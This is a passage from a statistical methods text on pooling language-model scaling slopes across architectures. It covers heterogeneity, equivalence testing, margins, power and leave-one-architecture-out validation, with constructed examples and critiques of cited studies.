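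Pooling slopes without their coefficients can also mislead. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families, including Mamba and hybrid models. The fitted constants often differed dramatically between families, but the coefficient and the exponent for model size tended to vary together. A larger coefficient can offset a steeper exponent, so that different fits predict nearly the same losses over the measured range. This may be why a size term borrowed from another family often predicted losses well. A meta-analysis of the exponents alone could therefore find large differences between architectures whose curves are similar.

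### Why four architectures are too few

The example's τ of 0.025 is very uncertain because it is estimated from only four slopes. A 95% interval for τ, which includes every value that would make the observed Q unsurprising, runs from 0 to about 0.18. All architectures would share a slope if τ were 0, but if it were 0.18, 95% of architectures would have slopes between about −0.63 and +0.07, so some would fail more often as they grew.

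The Q test has the same weakness. If the true τ were 0.04, about as large as a typical standard error in the example, the test would detect it only about 27% of the time with four architectures. Choosing random effects after Q rejects equal slopes, as *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* describes, is a poor rule here because the test will usually miss real differences. The paper's other advice, to report a confidence interval for τ², is more useful.

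Because τ describes how architectures differ from one another, the number of architectures in the study limits how well anyone can estimate it. Similarly, measuring four people's heights, even to the nearest micrometre, is a poor way to estimate how much height varies in a country. Testing more sizes of each architecture makes its slope more precise, particularly if they extend the range, and using more test items reduces the noise in each failure rate. Both reduce s_j, but a good estimate of τ also requires more architectures.

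The table below shows how far the prediction interval extends on each side of the average, assuming that the estimate of τ stays at 0.025:

| Architectures | Precision as in the example | Slopes measured without any error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.145 | ±0.118 |
| 6 | ±0.086 | ±0.074 |
| 10 | ±0.066 | ±0.060 |
| 20 | ±0.056 | ±0.053 |

Adding two architectures measured with ordinary precision narrows the interval more than measuring the original four perfectly would. Most of the narrowing comes from the multiplier t, which falls from 4.30 to 2.78 because six architectures provide a better estimate of τ. Beyond ten architectures, the interval hardly narrows, because its remaining width mostly reflects real variation between architectures.

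Romanou and colleagues' results show the same limit in real data. Despite the size of their benchmark, the 95% interval for the average slope across families was wide, at 0.14 to 0.73 in their main analysis and 0.06 to 0.62 in a version without random intercepts for questions. These slopes are for correct answers, so larger is better. If we treat their six family slopes as having no measurement error, the prediction formula gives a range of −0.15 to 0.81 for a seventh family, which includes zero, so that family might not improve with size at all.

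What counts as a separate architecture also matters. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on certain problems in all four families it studied (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral). It calls the effect "architecture-independent", but all four families are transformers, so the sample contains only one broad architecture. Four out of four is also weak evidence that the effect holds across model families. If only half of all families showed the effect, all four families in a random sample would still show it about 6% of the time.

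When a study includes several families of each architecture, a nested model can separate the two sources of variation:

b_jk = b + v_j + g_jk + e_jk

where v_j is the deviation of architecture j and g_jk is the further deviation of family k within it. With only one family per architecture, v and g always appear together and the data can't separate them. The variation among transformer families would then inflate the estimate of τ for architectures.

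The prediction interval also assumes that the fifth architecture comes from the same population as the other four. If A to D are all transformer variants, the interval applies to another transformer variant but not to a state-space model, and no formula can correct for that.

Researchers in a related area have been able to work with many more units. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, ran a meta-analysis of 126 software agents, each a combination of a language model and a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. They estimated how an agent's behaviour relates to its success. For 47 agents, a lower error rate went with solving more problems, and for 48 a higher error rate did, so the average effect would have described hardly any of them. They then used meta-regression, which adds a known property z_j of each unit to the model:

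b_j = b + c · z_j + v_j + e_j

The framework explained 64% of the variation between agents in average number of turns, and the language model explained 10%. The same method could test whether, for example, recurrent layers predict a flatter scaling slope. But with four architectures, the regression would have only two degrees of freedom left after estimating b and c.

### Pooling the link to failures instead

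Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid pooling the slope altogether. They split the law into two steps:

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

logit(E) ≈ β · S + α

Here C is training compute, E is the error on a task, and S is a small set of capability scores calculated from standard benchmarks. The first step, from compute to capability, has a separate slope θ_f and intercept ν_f for each family f. The second step, from capability to error, is the same for all families. Across 77 base models from 21 families, a single score, roughly a weighted average of the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation.

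Within each family, this score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the slopes ranged from 0.13 for OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama. Llama and Llama-2, which have very similar designs, had slopes of 0.38 and 0.52. Part of the spread may come from the range of compute, since the families with steeper slopes were mostly trained with more compute. Small models score close to chance on several of these benchmarks, which would flatten the slope of any family with many small models.

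This method lets a researcher use models from many families to learn how capability relates to failures on a difficult task. It assumes that architectures with the same benchmark scores fail equally often on the task, which is similar to the earlier assumption of a common link between loss and failure. The forecaster still doesn't know θ_f for a new architecture and can't estimate it from one model, so the method doesn't show how quickly that architecture will improve with scale.

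### No study combines the three tests

No published study appears to have pooled failure-rate slopes across clearly different language model architectures, tested whether the slopes are equivalent, and predicted each architecture's slope from the others. Several studies have done part of this. Schwethelm and colleagues pooled exponents under controlled conditions, but the exponents were for training loss and the models were variants of one design. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) ran a formal equivalence test on different ways of routing tokens to experts, but it compared loss levels rather than slopes.

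*Predictable Confabulations* measured actual failures, namely invented references, in four families of dense models. Each family had only three to six models, so the study treats the separate fits as descriptive. It also collected results for mixture-of-experts models but left them out of the main analysis.

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) has the most suitable measurements within each architecture, although its models recognise images and have fewer than 20 million parameters. It plots log error rate against log size for two architectures, one at 8 sizes and the other at 10, with five training runs at each size. A design like this can compare two slopes precisely, but with only two architectures the prediction formula has zero degrees of freedom, so it can't give a range for a third architecture's slope.

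## Testing whether slopes are equivalent

The four constructed slopes in the last section were −0.30 for architecture A, −0.27 for B, −0.34 for C and −0.22 for D, and the Q test gave no clear evidence that they differ. A significance test like this one can provide evidence that slopes differ, but not that they are equal. The slopes may be equal, or the measurements may be too noisy to show how far apart they are.

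The slopes of C and D are the furthest apart, differing by 0.12 with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.064, so p is about 0.06 and the difference is not significant at the 5% level. But a true difference of 0.12 would change the ratio between the two architectures' failure rates by a factor of 1.74 over a hundredfold increase in size. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to just above zero, so the data are compatible with equal slopes and with a gap twice as large as the measured one.

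Worse, noise makes a non-significant result more likely. If all the standard errors were three times as large, the p-value for C and D would rise to about 0.53. If researchers treated non-significance as evidence of equality, the least precise study would appear to give the strongest support for a shared slope.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts by assuming that the slopes differ by an important amount and looks for evidence against that. This requires an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that the researcher is willing to treat as negligible. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), has two null hypotheses about the true difference Δ:

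Δ ≤ −m and Δ ≥ m

If d is the measured difference and SE is its standard error, the researcher rejects the first hypothesis at the 5% level when (d + m)/SE is above 1.645, and the second when (d − m)/SE is below −1.645. The slopes count as equivalent only if the researcher rejects both hypotheses.

A simpler way to apply the same rule is to declare the slopes equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 · SE, lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate, which leaves out 5% at each end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both below −m and above m.

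With a margin of 0.10, these are the results for the constructed slopes:

| Pair | Difference | Standard error | p for a difference | 90% interval | Chance of passing if the slopes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.03 | 0.050 | 0.55 | −0.112 to 0.052 | 28% |
| A and C | 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.49 | −0.056 to 0.136 | 6% |
| A and D | −0.08 | 0.050 | 0.11 | −0.162 to 0.002 | 28% |
| B and C | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.27 | −0.035 to 0.175 | 0% |
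| B and D | −0.05 | 0.057 | 0.38 | −0.143 to 0.043 | 10% |
| C and D | −0.12 | 0.064 | 0.06 | −0.225 to −0.015 | 0% |

The slopes are too uncertain to tell whether they differ or are equivalent in any of the six pairs. No pair shows a significant difference or passes the equivalence test. For A and B, the data rule out a difference of +0.10 but not one of −0.10.

The last column shows that this outcome was likely from the start. For B and C, and for C and D, the 90% interval extends 0.105 on each side of the measured difference. This is more than the margin, so those pairs would fail the equivalence test even if their measured slopes were identical.

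In a very precise study, two slopes can instead be both significantly different and equivalent. If they differ by 0.04 with a standard error of 0.015, the difference is significant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.065. That interval lies within a margin of 0.10, so the slopes are equivalent by that standard, and the difference is too small to matter to someone who chose that margin.

### Setting the margin

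The margin depends on how large a forecasting error someone can tolerate, so statistics can't determine it. If a borrowed slope is wrong by m, extrapolating over a K-fold increase in size makes the predicted failure rate wrong by a factor of K^m. With a margin of 0.10 and a hundredfold increase, the factor is 100^0.10, or 1.58. In the earlier example, where a new architecture fails on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters and the borrowed slope is −0.28, the forecast at 100 billion is 5.5%. A slope error of 0.10 in either direction would change it to 3.5% or 8.7%.

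Solving for m gives the margin for a tolerable error factor R:

m = log R / log K

| Tolerable error in the forecast | Tenfold extrapolation | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.25 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Factor of 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.066 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Two slopes can therefore be equivalent for someone planning the next model and not for someone forecasting three generations ahead.

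The margin also has to suit the quantity on the vertical axis. The training losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 fell with a slope of −0.076, so with a margin of 0.10, a model whose loss didn't improve with size at all would count as equivalent. Logit slopes are steeper than logarithmic slopes wherever failures are common, so they need a wider margin for the same forecasting error.

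A margin on failure rates also cannot replace a margin on slopes. Suppose one architecture fails on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters and 5% at 100 billion, while another fails on 22% and 3%. The failure rates are within 2 percentage points of each other at both sizes, but the slopes are −0.30 and −0.43, a difference of 0.13. Two points are a larger fraction of a 5% failure rate than of a 20% one, so architectures can pass an equivalence test at every measured size even though their extrapolated failure rates diverge.

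### How precise the slopes have to be

A useful study needs a good chance of declaring equivalence when the slopes really are equal. For a true difference of zero, that chance, the power of the test, is

power = 2 · Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula applies when m/SE is above 1.645, and below that the power is zero. For 80% power, Φ has to be 0.90, so m/SE has to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93. With a margin of 0.10, the difference needs a standard error of 0.034. If the two slopes are equally precise and their errors are independent, each needs a standard error of 0.034/√2, or 0.024. None of the four constructed slopes is that precise.

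The standard error of a slope depends on the scatter of the models around the line and on how widely their sizes are spread:

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(x_i − x̄)²

Here x is again the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, and σ is the residual scatter in log10 failure rate. Suppose that σ is 0.05, which means that a typical model fails about 12% more or less often than the line predicts. Five sizes, evenly spaced over a hundredfold range, give each slope a standard error of 0.032, and the test has only 45% power. The test needs eleven sizes for each architecture, or about twelve with a t distribution, which accounts for estimating the scatter from the same data. The longest series in Wu and Wei's comparison of model families had seven sizes.

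Widening the range of model sizes reduces the slope's standard error more than adding sizes within the same range. Five models over a thousandfold range give a standard error of 0.021, which is lower than eleven models give over a hundredfold range. Placing models only at the two ends of the range is also efficient, but the researcher then can't check whether the trend is straight, and a slope means little if it isn't.

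More test items reduce only part of the scatter. A model that fails on 5% of 1,000 items has a sampling error of about 0.06 in log10 failure rate, which a larger test would reduce, but other noise comes from the model itself. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured this noise in models whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Singh compressed each of four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and repeated this with five random samples of calibration text. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the standard error from the limited number of questions was only about 0.4 percentage points, while accuracy varied between calibration samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points. In five of eight comparisons, changing the calibration sample reversed which method scored higher. Random variation in training may similarly change a scaling slope, and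 only repeated training runs can show by how much.

### A planning formula with too little power

Compression studies often claim that a compressed model is as good as the original, and Singh provides a formula for the number of test items needed to support such a claim:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √p_d / m)²

where p_d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is now a margin on accuracy. Singh describes the formula as giving 80% power when the true difference is zero. The value 0.842 is the 80th percentile of the normal distribution, so each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of passing. But equivalence requires both to pass. With a true difference of zero, the estimate can go too far in either direction, and each test fails 20% of the time on different occasions. Both pass only 60% of the time.

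For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so the calculation needs the 90th percentile, 1.282, as in the slope calculation above. This raises the number of items by 39%. For example, with a margin of 2 percentage points and a disagreement rate of 12%, the median in Singh's data, the number rises from 1,855 to about 2,570. Singh also states that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than certifying equivalence. With the corrected value, detection takes fewer items, about 2,350 for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power.

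The formula assumes the true difference is exactly zero, which is the case that needs the least data. If two slopes truly differ by 0.05 and the margin is 0.10, the true difference is only 0.05 from the nearer equivalence limit, instead of 0.10. The standard error of the difference then has to be 0.020 instead of 0.034, which takes almost three times as much data.

Singh's main recommendation, to test both models on the same items, still holds after the correction. The models usually agree on most items, so the difference between their scores is much less noisy than it would be with two independent samples. At the median disagreement rate, treating the results as independent would raise the required sample size about fourfold.

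Slope comparisons can use the same idea. A research group can train both architectures at the same sizes on the same data, test them on the same items, and subtract one log failure rate from the other at each size. The slope of those differences against log size is the difference between the two slopes. The subtraction cancels any scatter that the architectures share, such as scatter from a training corpus that suits one size unusually well. If the two architectures' residuals have a correlation of 0.5, about seven sizes are enough instead of twelve.

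### Equivalence claims in published research

Researchers often claim equivalence without such a test. Singh audited 16 published claims that compression leaves a language model's performance practically unchanged. None gave a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six cited the measured result itself. Singh also compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 sets of public test results. At a margin of 2 points, about 7% passed the equivalence test, while 71% showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Like the constructed slopes, most of these comparisons had too little data to settle the question.

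In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced a transformer's feed-forward layers with several alternatives, including layers that learn their own activation functions. They trained each of the four main designs ten times at about 14 million parameters and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 63.1%, and they call the designs "benchmark-equivalent". They use the term descriptively and leave a formal equivalence test to future work, suggesting ±1.0 point as a possible margin.

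Their published means and confidence intervals allow an approximate version of that test. The best design, GR-KAN, beat the standard layer by 0.69 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.31 to 1.07. The difference is significant, and the two designs fail the equivalence test because the interval extends slightly beyond the suggested margin. SwiGLU, a common transformer layer, also narrowly fails against the standard layer, while the other four pairs pass. Both failing pairs would pass with a margin of 1.1 points, so the margin has to be chosen before the test. The study used only one model size on this benchmark, so even a clear pass would not have shown that the designs improve at the same rate.

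A formal equivalence test can show less than its summary suggests. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network probe, both of which use a transformer's internal activations to predict where its errors will be unusually large. Across ten models, the average difference in the probes' performance, measured as a rank correlation, was equivalent to zero within ±0.03. Carmichael set this margin at twice 0.015, a bound on how much the three best layers of a model differed. The margin is therefore based on the measurement's imprecision, and readers still have to judge whether a difference of 0.03 matters in practice.

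The test concerned the average over the models, so individual models could differ by more than the margin. It also used matched training settings for the two probes. When Carmichael tuned the neural network's settings, the network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons. Similarly, two architectures with equivalent slopes under one training recipe could have different slopes once someone tuned the recipe for each.

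In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested a slope that was not a scaling slope. They asked language models to rank simulated patients and gradually made certain fields in the patients' records more informative. They compared how much each model relied on those fields with how much a statistical learner did after seeing the same examples. A slope of 1 means that the model adjusts as much as the learner, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The average slope over three models was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13, which lies inside a margin of ±0.15. They translate this margin into about 3.5 percentage points of reliance over the tested range. Because they chose the margin after collecting the data, they call the result descriptive.

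The individual slopes are much less certain than the average. Wu and Xiao report eight slopes, for four models with two sets of field names, and all eight 95% intervals extend beyond ±0.15. When they remeasured one model with two responses to each prompt, its slope was 0.28 instead of 0.08. An average over architectures could hide the same kind of variation, since slopes of −0.10 and −0.50 have the same average as two slopes of −0.30.

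### Testing many pairs and choosing margins late

None of these studies tested whether failure-rate slopes are equivalent across architectures, but Haller and colleagues' experiment with replaced attention layers allows a rough test. The transformer teacher and the student with Gated DeltaNet layers both had slopes of about −0.16 over three sizes. If the scatter around the fitted line is the same for all eight designs in that experiment, the difference between these two slopes has a standard error of about 0.022 and a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.04. Under that assumption, the slopes are equivalent within 0.10 and even within 0.05.

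However, this calculation singles out Gated DeltaNet because its slope matched the teacher's, and the closest of seven students will look similar partly by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by seven, the Bonferroni correction, widens the interval to about ±0.07. The slopes are then still equivalent within 0.10, but not within 0.05. The wider margin is adequate for a forecaster who can accept an error of a factor of 1.58 over a hundredfold increase. Because the comparison covers only three sizes and the students inherited weights from the teacher, it is modest evidence that one recurrent layer scales like attention, and no evidence that the other six do.

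A researcher who tests all six pairs among four architectures and reports whichever ones pass needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because each test is another chance to make a false claim. For example, if two of the architectures share one slope, the other two share another, and the two slopes differ by exactly the margin, four of the six pairs could pass falsely. If all the slopes are equally precise, the risk of at least one false claim can then reach about 15%. A researcher who claims that all four slopes are equivalent needs no correction, because every pair has to pass, and a pair that truly differs by more than the margin passes at most 5% of the time.

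The stronger claim is hard to establish because all six pairs of slopes must pass the equivalence test. If the four true slopes are equal and each estimate has a standard error of 0.024, any single pair has an 80% chance of passing, but all six pass together only a little over 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a standard error of about 0.020 for each slope. With the same scatter as before, that means about 18 model sizes per architecture over a hundredfold range, or 72 models in total. Over a thousandfold range, seven sizes per architecture would be enough.

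If the margin is chosen after the results, the test no longer limits the chance of a false claim of equivalence, because anyone who can see the intervals can choose a margin wide enough to contain them. In the constructed example, A and B would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.12, and every pair would with a margin of 0.23.

Singh's audit shows how easily this can happen even with a registered plan. The plan set a margin of 2 points but allowed a claim's own margin where its source stated one. Singh at first treated the largest difference each source reported as its margin, which raised the number of claims with too few test items from 1 of 12 to 5. Singh later withdrew that interpretation because a measured difference is not a margin. The count then returned to 1, now out of 11.

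When nobody set a margin in advance, the best option is to report the 90% interval and let readers apply their own margin. For A and B, a study could report that the data support equivalence for any margin above 0.112. A forecaster who can accept a margin of 0.15 could then treat the slopes as equivalent, but the evidence would be insufficient for one who needs 0.05.

### From the tested architectures to all architectures

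Suppose a very large study showed that the slopes of architectures A, B, C and D are all within 0.10 of one another. A forecaster could then use the slope of any one of them for the other three. But an equivalence test, like the interaction test, covers only the architectures in the data, so the result would not show that a fifth architecture has a similar slope.

Whether slopes are equivalent across architectures in general depends on τ, the standard deviation of true slopes between architectures. If slopes are normally distributed, the difference between the slopes of two randomly chosen architectures has a standard deviation of √2 · τ. For 95% of pairs to differ by less than 0.10, τ has to be below 0.036. The equivalence test is therefore one-sided and requires the upper confidence limit for τ to be below 0.036. In the constructed example, the estimate of τ was 0.025, but the 95% interval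 extended to about 0.18.

Measuring the slopes more precisely can't fix this. If the slopes of four architectures were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper 95% limit for τ would still be 0.058. With the same standard deviation, bringing that limit below 0.036 would require at least eight architectures that were a fair sample of the designs the forecaster might encounter.

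## Predicting an architecture left out of the fit

A researcher with data on four architectures can test how well a scaling law predicts a new one by fitting the law to three of them, predicting the fourth, and comparing the prediction with the fourth's measurements. Repeating this for each architecture in turn is called leave-one-architecture-out validation. An equivalence test on the four architectures doesn't show how a fifth will scale.

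Many studies leave something out of a fit, but it is often smaller than an architecture, and the test then covers less:

| Left out | Still in the fit | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Other sizes in the same family | Mostly filling gaps between known sizes |
| The largest size | Smaller sizes of every architecture | Extrapolating along a known line |
| One family | Other families of the same architecture | A new developer's data and recipe |
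| One architecture, with all its families | Other architectures only | A new design |

### The jackknife and held-out prediction

A researcher who leaves out one architecture at a time can calculate two things. The jackknife measures how far the pooled slope moves when an architecture is missing. Held-out prediction measures how far the pooled slope of the remaining architectures is from the slope of the missing one. For the four constructed slopes, weighted by their precision, the results are:

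| Left out | Its own slope | Pooled slope of the other three | Movement from −0.281 | Prediction error | Error factor over a hundredfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.268 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 1.16 |
| B | −0.27 | −0.284 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.07 |
| C | −0.34 | −0.271 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 1.37 |
| D | −0.22 | −0.299 | 0.018 | 0.079 | 1.44 |

Leaving out one architecture changes the pooled slope by at most 0.018, but the errors in predicting the omitted architecture's slope are several times larger. Using the slope of the other three architectures to predict D's failure rate would underestimate it by a factor of 1.44 over a hundredfold increase in size.

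The prediction error always equals the movement divided by the left-out architecture's share of the total weight. D has 23% of the weight, so its error is 4.4 times the movement. With 20 equally precise architectures, each error would be 20 times the movement. The jackknife therefore looks more stable as a study adds architectures, even if the law predicts new ones no better.

The jackknife can estimate the standard error of the average slope. The refitted slopes lie close together because they share most of their data, so the formula multiplies their standard deviation by (k − 1)/√k, where k is the number of architectures. This gives 0.021, close to the 0.023 from the random-effects analysis.

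Prediction errors also include measurement noise. If all four true slopes were equal, noise of the size given by the standard errors would still produce a typical (root-mean-square) prediction error of about 0.046. The observed value is 0.055, so the predictions provide little evidence that the architectures' true slopes differ, consistent with the Q test result.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, measured how well six Pythia models' preferences between sentences such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books" correlate with human judgements. The correlation rose with model size, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and they fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.092. They then used a jackknife, refitting the power law with one model left out at a time, and got exponents from 0.079 to 0.102. They call this cross-validation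 but report only the exponents, not how well each fit predicted the missing model.

Their published correlations allow a rough version of that test. A plain power law fitted to the five smaller models predicts a correlation of 0.84 for the largest, but the measured value is 0.78. The prediction is too high because the measured gains shrink as the models grow, while under a power law with a positive exponent, each tenfold increase in size raises the correlation by more than the last.

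All six models also share one architecture, so even accurate predictions would not have tested a new one. Guo and colleagues base their claim of generality on a comparison at about 7 billion parameters, where LLaMA-2 and OLMo score close to Pythia. Those are transformers too, and a comparison at one size can check only the fitted line's height, not its slope. The Pythia exponent transfers badly to LLaMA-2. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation of 0.79, it predicts 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which reaches 0.83.

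A law can also predict well when its coefficients are unstable. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) fits a law to mixture-of-experts models trained on text, images and sound. One coefficient describes how much audio data helps the model learn text. When the researchers left out one model size at a time, this coefficient averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so even its sign was uncertain. Yet the full law predicted eight of nine losses in three new training runs to within 2.6%. A coefficient can vary this much without harming the forecast if it has little effect on the loss or if other coefficients compensate.

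### Placing the new line

A pooled slope gives the steepness of a new architecture's line but not its height. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted benchmark scores for 285 models from 170 families, using four underlying skills. In their model, all families share the same slopes, but each has its own intercept for each skill. At 1 trillion training tokens, a family one standard deviation above average in mathematics performs like an average family whose models are ten times as large, and for common-sense reasoning the figure is about three times. Without a measurement of the new family, a forecast with a perfect slope could therefore easily be off by the equivalent of a severalfold change in model size.

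A fair test of a shared slope gives the forecaster at least one small model of the missing architecture. The steps are:

1. Remove every model of that architecture and estimate the pooled slope from the others.
2. Return one small model, and draw a line with the pooled slope through its failure rate.
3. Extend the line to the architecture's largest model and record the difference between the predicted and measured log10 failure rates.
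4. Compare this error with that of a line fitted only to the architecture's own smaller models.

If D fails on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters, the borrowed slope of −0.299 predicts 5.0% at 100 billion, while D's own slope gives 7.3%. The borrowed slope's prediction is too low by a factor of 1.44, or 0.16 in log10 units. In log units, an error of this factor is the same size whether failures are common or rare. In percentage points, it would seem negligible for any architecture that rarely fails.

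The comparison in the last step matters because the forecaster could ignore the other architectures altogether. Suppose that models scatter around their line by 0.05 in log10 failure rate, and that the forecaster has models spaced tenfold apart, up to 10 billion parameters, and wants to predict the failure rate at 100 billion. The alternative is to borrow a slope and start from the 10-billion-parameter model alone. In this constructed case:

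| Sizes of the new architecture | Typical error of its own fitted line | Borrowing is better if the slope error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Factor of 1.29 | 0.100 |
| 3 | Factor of 1.19 | 0.058 |
| 4 | Factor of 1.15 | 0.035 |

The slope borrowed for D has an error of 0.079, which would make it more accurate than a line through two of D's own models but less accurate than a line through three. A shared slope is therefore most useful for a very new architecture and soon loses its advantage as developers train more sizes. A mixed model combines the borrowed slope with the one estimated from the architecture's own models.

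### A trial on eight designs

Haller and colleagues' measurements of attention and seven recurrent replacements provide real failure rates on which to try this procedure. The table below gives two forecasts of each design's failure rate at 1.7 billion parameters. The first, the borrowed forecast, starts from the design's 360-million-parameter model and uses the average slope of the other seven designs. The second extends a line through the design's own two smaller models.

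| Layer left out | Borrowed slope | Own two smaller models | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39% | 36% | 37% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 45% | 45% | 41% |
| DeltaNet | 49% | 54% | 44% |
| xLSTM | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| RetNet | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| GLA | 45% | 44% | 46% |
| Kimi | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Linear attention | 52% | 57% | 55% |

Both methods miss by about 6% of the failure rate on average, and each is closer for four of the eight designs. The borrowed slope helps most with DeltaNet, whose two smaller models give a misleadingly flat line. It does worse than the design's own line for linear attention, which improves unusually slowly. The borrowed slope makes such a design look better than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a forecaster worried about failures.

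This is encouraging but modest evidence for using a slope fitted to other architectures. The forecasts cover less than a fivefold increase in size, so an error of 0.05 in the slope changes them by only about 8%, compared with 26% over a hundredfold increase. The recurrent designs' inherited weights may also have made their slopes more alike.

### Holding out sizes and sparsity levels

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, tested a shared exponent directly against a varying one, although they predicted training settings rather than failures. They looked for the learning rate and batch size that minimise loss in mixture-of-experts models. Their formula for the best learning rate is

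η = k · C^γ · A^δ

where C is training compute and A is the share of experts active for each token. The exponent γ is the same at every level of sparsity. In a rival formula, γ changes with A. Tian and colleagues left out each of four values of A in turn, including the dense case in which every expert is active, and separately left out each of six model sizes. For each fold they repeated the whole analysis without the missing data.

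| Law for the learning rate | Typical error, new sparsity level | Typical error, new size |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores sparsity | 28% | 24% |
| Shared exponent | 11% | 13% |
| Exponent varies with sparsity | 11% | 15% |

Allowing the exponent to vary did not improve the predictions, so the simpler law is a reasonable choice. But the intervals for the errors overlap, and Tian and colleagues say they have too few groups to rule out a varying exponent.

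Their law can predict the height of a new line without an anchor because sparsity is a number, and the term A^δ gives a value for any level of sparsity, including untested ones. No comparable number places a state-space model between a transformer and an LSTM, so a forecaster has to measure at least one model of the new design.

Tian and colleagues also made a prediction for a larger, sparser model before looking at its losses. Settings from two earlier formulas, used with their published coefficients, gave losses 0.7% and 0.9% higher than settings from Tian and colleagues' formula. Refitting the earlier formulas to the new data reduced the gap to only about 0.1%. The form of a law may therefore transfer better than its coefficients, although the published coefficients came from different training methods as well as different architectures.

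Extrapolating to a larger size can test whether a small difference in slopes is real. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied DiLoCo, which trains several copies of a model separately and merges them at intervals. Their "leave-one-out validation" leaves out only the largest of seven sizes, at 2.4 billion parameters. Separate exponents for one, two, four and eight copies predicted the loss at that size no better on average than a shared exponent did, and both had an error of about 1.2%.

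They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. According to the separate fits, DiLoCo with four copies has a slightly steeper slope than ordinary training and should overtake it at about 4 billion parameters. But at 10 billion, its loss was still 0.3% to 0.4% higher. The fitted difference in slope, 0.004, was too small to support the forecast. All the models were transformers of one design, so the study tests a change of training method rather than architecture.

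Cai and colleagues ran a test closer to the anchored procedure for new families. They withheld large models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B, kept smaller members of the same families in the fit, and predicted the missing scores. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the measured score. This supports using a shared slope with a family's own intercept, but no family was wholly excluded, because the smaller models set the intercept and contributed to the slope.

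Coverage is also easy to achieve when the intervals are wide, as they were for two of the twelve benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR. Showing that the shared slope helps requires forecasts with smaller errors than a simpler rule gives. Forecasts from the related *Sloth* law from 2024 often did have smaller errors than those from simpler rules.

### Four errors that are not independent

Leaving out each of the four architectures in turn gives four prediction errors, but these contain less information than four independent forecasts would, because any two of the fits share two of their three training architectures. If the slopes are equally precise, the signed errors always add up to zero, so three of them determine the fourth. An average error near zero is therefore no evidence that the law is unbiased.

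With so little information, the size of the errors is also uncertain. If the slopes are normally distributed and equally precise, the typical error of 0.055 in the constructed example has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.21. Over a hundredfold increase in size, an error of 0.03 puts the prediction off by a factor of 1.15, and an error of 0.21 puts it off by a factor of 2.6.

Leaving out one architecture at a time underestimates the error for a new design if the fit still includes variants of the architecture left out. Suppose two architectures are variants of one design with a slope of −0.30, and two others are variants of another with a slope of −0.20. Leaving out one of the steeper pair gives a pooled slope of −0.233 and an error of 0.067. Leaving out both gives a slope of −0.20 and an error of 0.10, which is the error a forecaster would have made if the steeper design were new. In the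 trial on recurrent layers, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi's layer all overwrite old memory entries, so a stricter test would leave out all three together.

Information can also leak through the choice of model. Charles and colleagues compared several more flexible formulas by their error on the largest size, but they also used that size to choose among 256 fits of each formula. The best formula, which let the exponent change with the number of copies, had an average error of 0.25%, and a similar one with a shared exponent had 0.35%. Because they used the supposedly unseen data to select both fits, the comparison is not a clean test of prediction. Cai and colleagues were more careful about another source of leakage. When they predicted a fine-tuned model, they left the original model of the same size and everything derived from it out of the fit.

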